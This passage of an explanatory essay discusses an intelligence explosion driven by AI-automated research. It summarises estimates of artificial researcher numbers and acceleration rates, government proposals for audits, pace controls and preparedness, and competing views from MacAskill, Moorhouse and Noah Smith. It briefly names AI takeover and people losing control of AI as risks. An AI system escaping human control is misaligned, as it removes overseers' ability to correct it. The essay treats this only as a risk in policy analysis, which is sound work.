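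AI laboratories hold most of the figures that would settle such questions. Chan and colleagues want companies to report what share of research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how spending is divided between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help separate AI's contribution from the effect of extra compute, which Tadepalli and METR disagree about. Chan and colleagues admit that defining the start of an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky". Their indicators would also reveal very little about a new paradigm developed in a small university group.

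### What people were asking for in autumn 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the release of increasingly powerful systems (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Chan and colleagues published their paper sixteen days later. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

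The paper is mainly about software gains from AI-run research. To estimate the scale of that research, it divides the roughly 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 that an AI model uses on a task of up to eight hours. The result is twenty million researcher-days of work each day. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives 2 million to 200 million artificial researchers, assuming that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

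Chan and colleagues also estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. In the growth model used earlier, they set a at 1.40 and b at 1.01, averages from three branches of AI research. If software currently doubles in efficiency every four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about seventeen months, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

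This result is fragile. In two of the three branches, the 90 percent interval for the returns to research includes values below 1, at which progress would slow. An a of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. If a and b were both half as large, the returns to research would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. On the other hand, the calculation starts from the present pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of artificial researchers.

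The authors don't ask governments to assume that an explosion will happen. They ask for three kinds of preparation:

- Governments should get a clear view of automated research through standard reports and independent auditors, perhaps working inside the companies as nuclear inspectors do.
- They should develop ways to control its pace, such as safety requirements, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and tools for verifying international agreements.
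- They should prepare society with emergency plans, defences against misuse, and safeguards that keep governments' own use of AI within the law.

Most of these measures are reasonable on the paper's evidence, because governments can build them now and decide later how firmly to use them. The paper also warns that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite. The list is incomplete as a plan for all three causes, since most of its controls apply to companies and data centres that governments can find.

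*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) starts from a broader set of problems. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force people to quickly make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions. Besides AI takeover, it covers destructive weapons, people seizing power, the lock-in of one group's values, digital minds that may deserve moral consideration, and claims to resources in space. It also covers new competitive pressures, damage to public knowledge, how to share the benefits of abundance, and problems nobody has thought of yet.

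MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't just align a superintelligence and leave everything else to it, because some of the problems will arise before such a system exists, and some chances to solve them will have passed by then. Rules about who may claim resources in space, for instance, are probably easier to agree on before anyone can reach those resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose both improving decision-making in general and working on particular problems. Since the problems come from the speed of technological change, much of this work would be useful whichever discovery caused the acceleration. But it would do little good if people lost control of AI at the start.

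In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco concerns whether self-improvement is near and whether to "pace the frontier" to prevent it. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. The evidence he summarises gives some support to sceptics of an explosion. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that new ideas are probably getting harder to find.

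Smith is right that many decisions don't depend on the outcome of this dispute. The DNA checks that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, for example, are worth having whether AI becomes able to design dangerous viruses in a week or over ten years. The same is true of protecting hospitals from cyberattacks. A government would be making a mistake if it waited for economists to agree on the returns to research before doing any of this.

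But the speed of a takeoff does affect when safeguards should be built. If a safeguard takes five years to build, a government facing a soft takeoff over ten years can build it, test it and correct its faults. In a hard takeoff that starts next year, the government would have to rely on whatever safeguards already existed. Governments therefore have good reason to start with the measures that take longest, such as international verification and vaccine manufacturing, and to delay those they could introduce in a few weeks.
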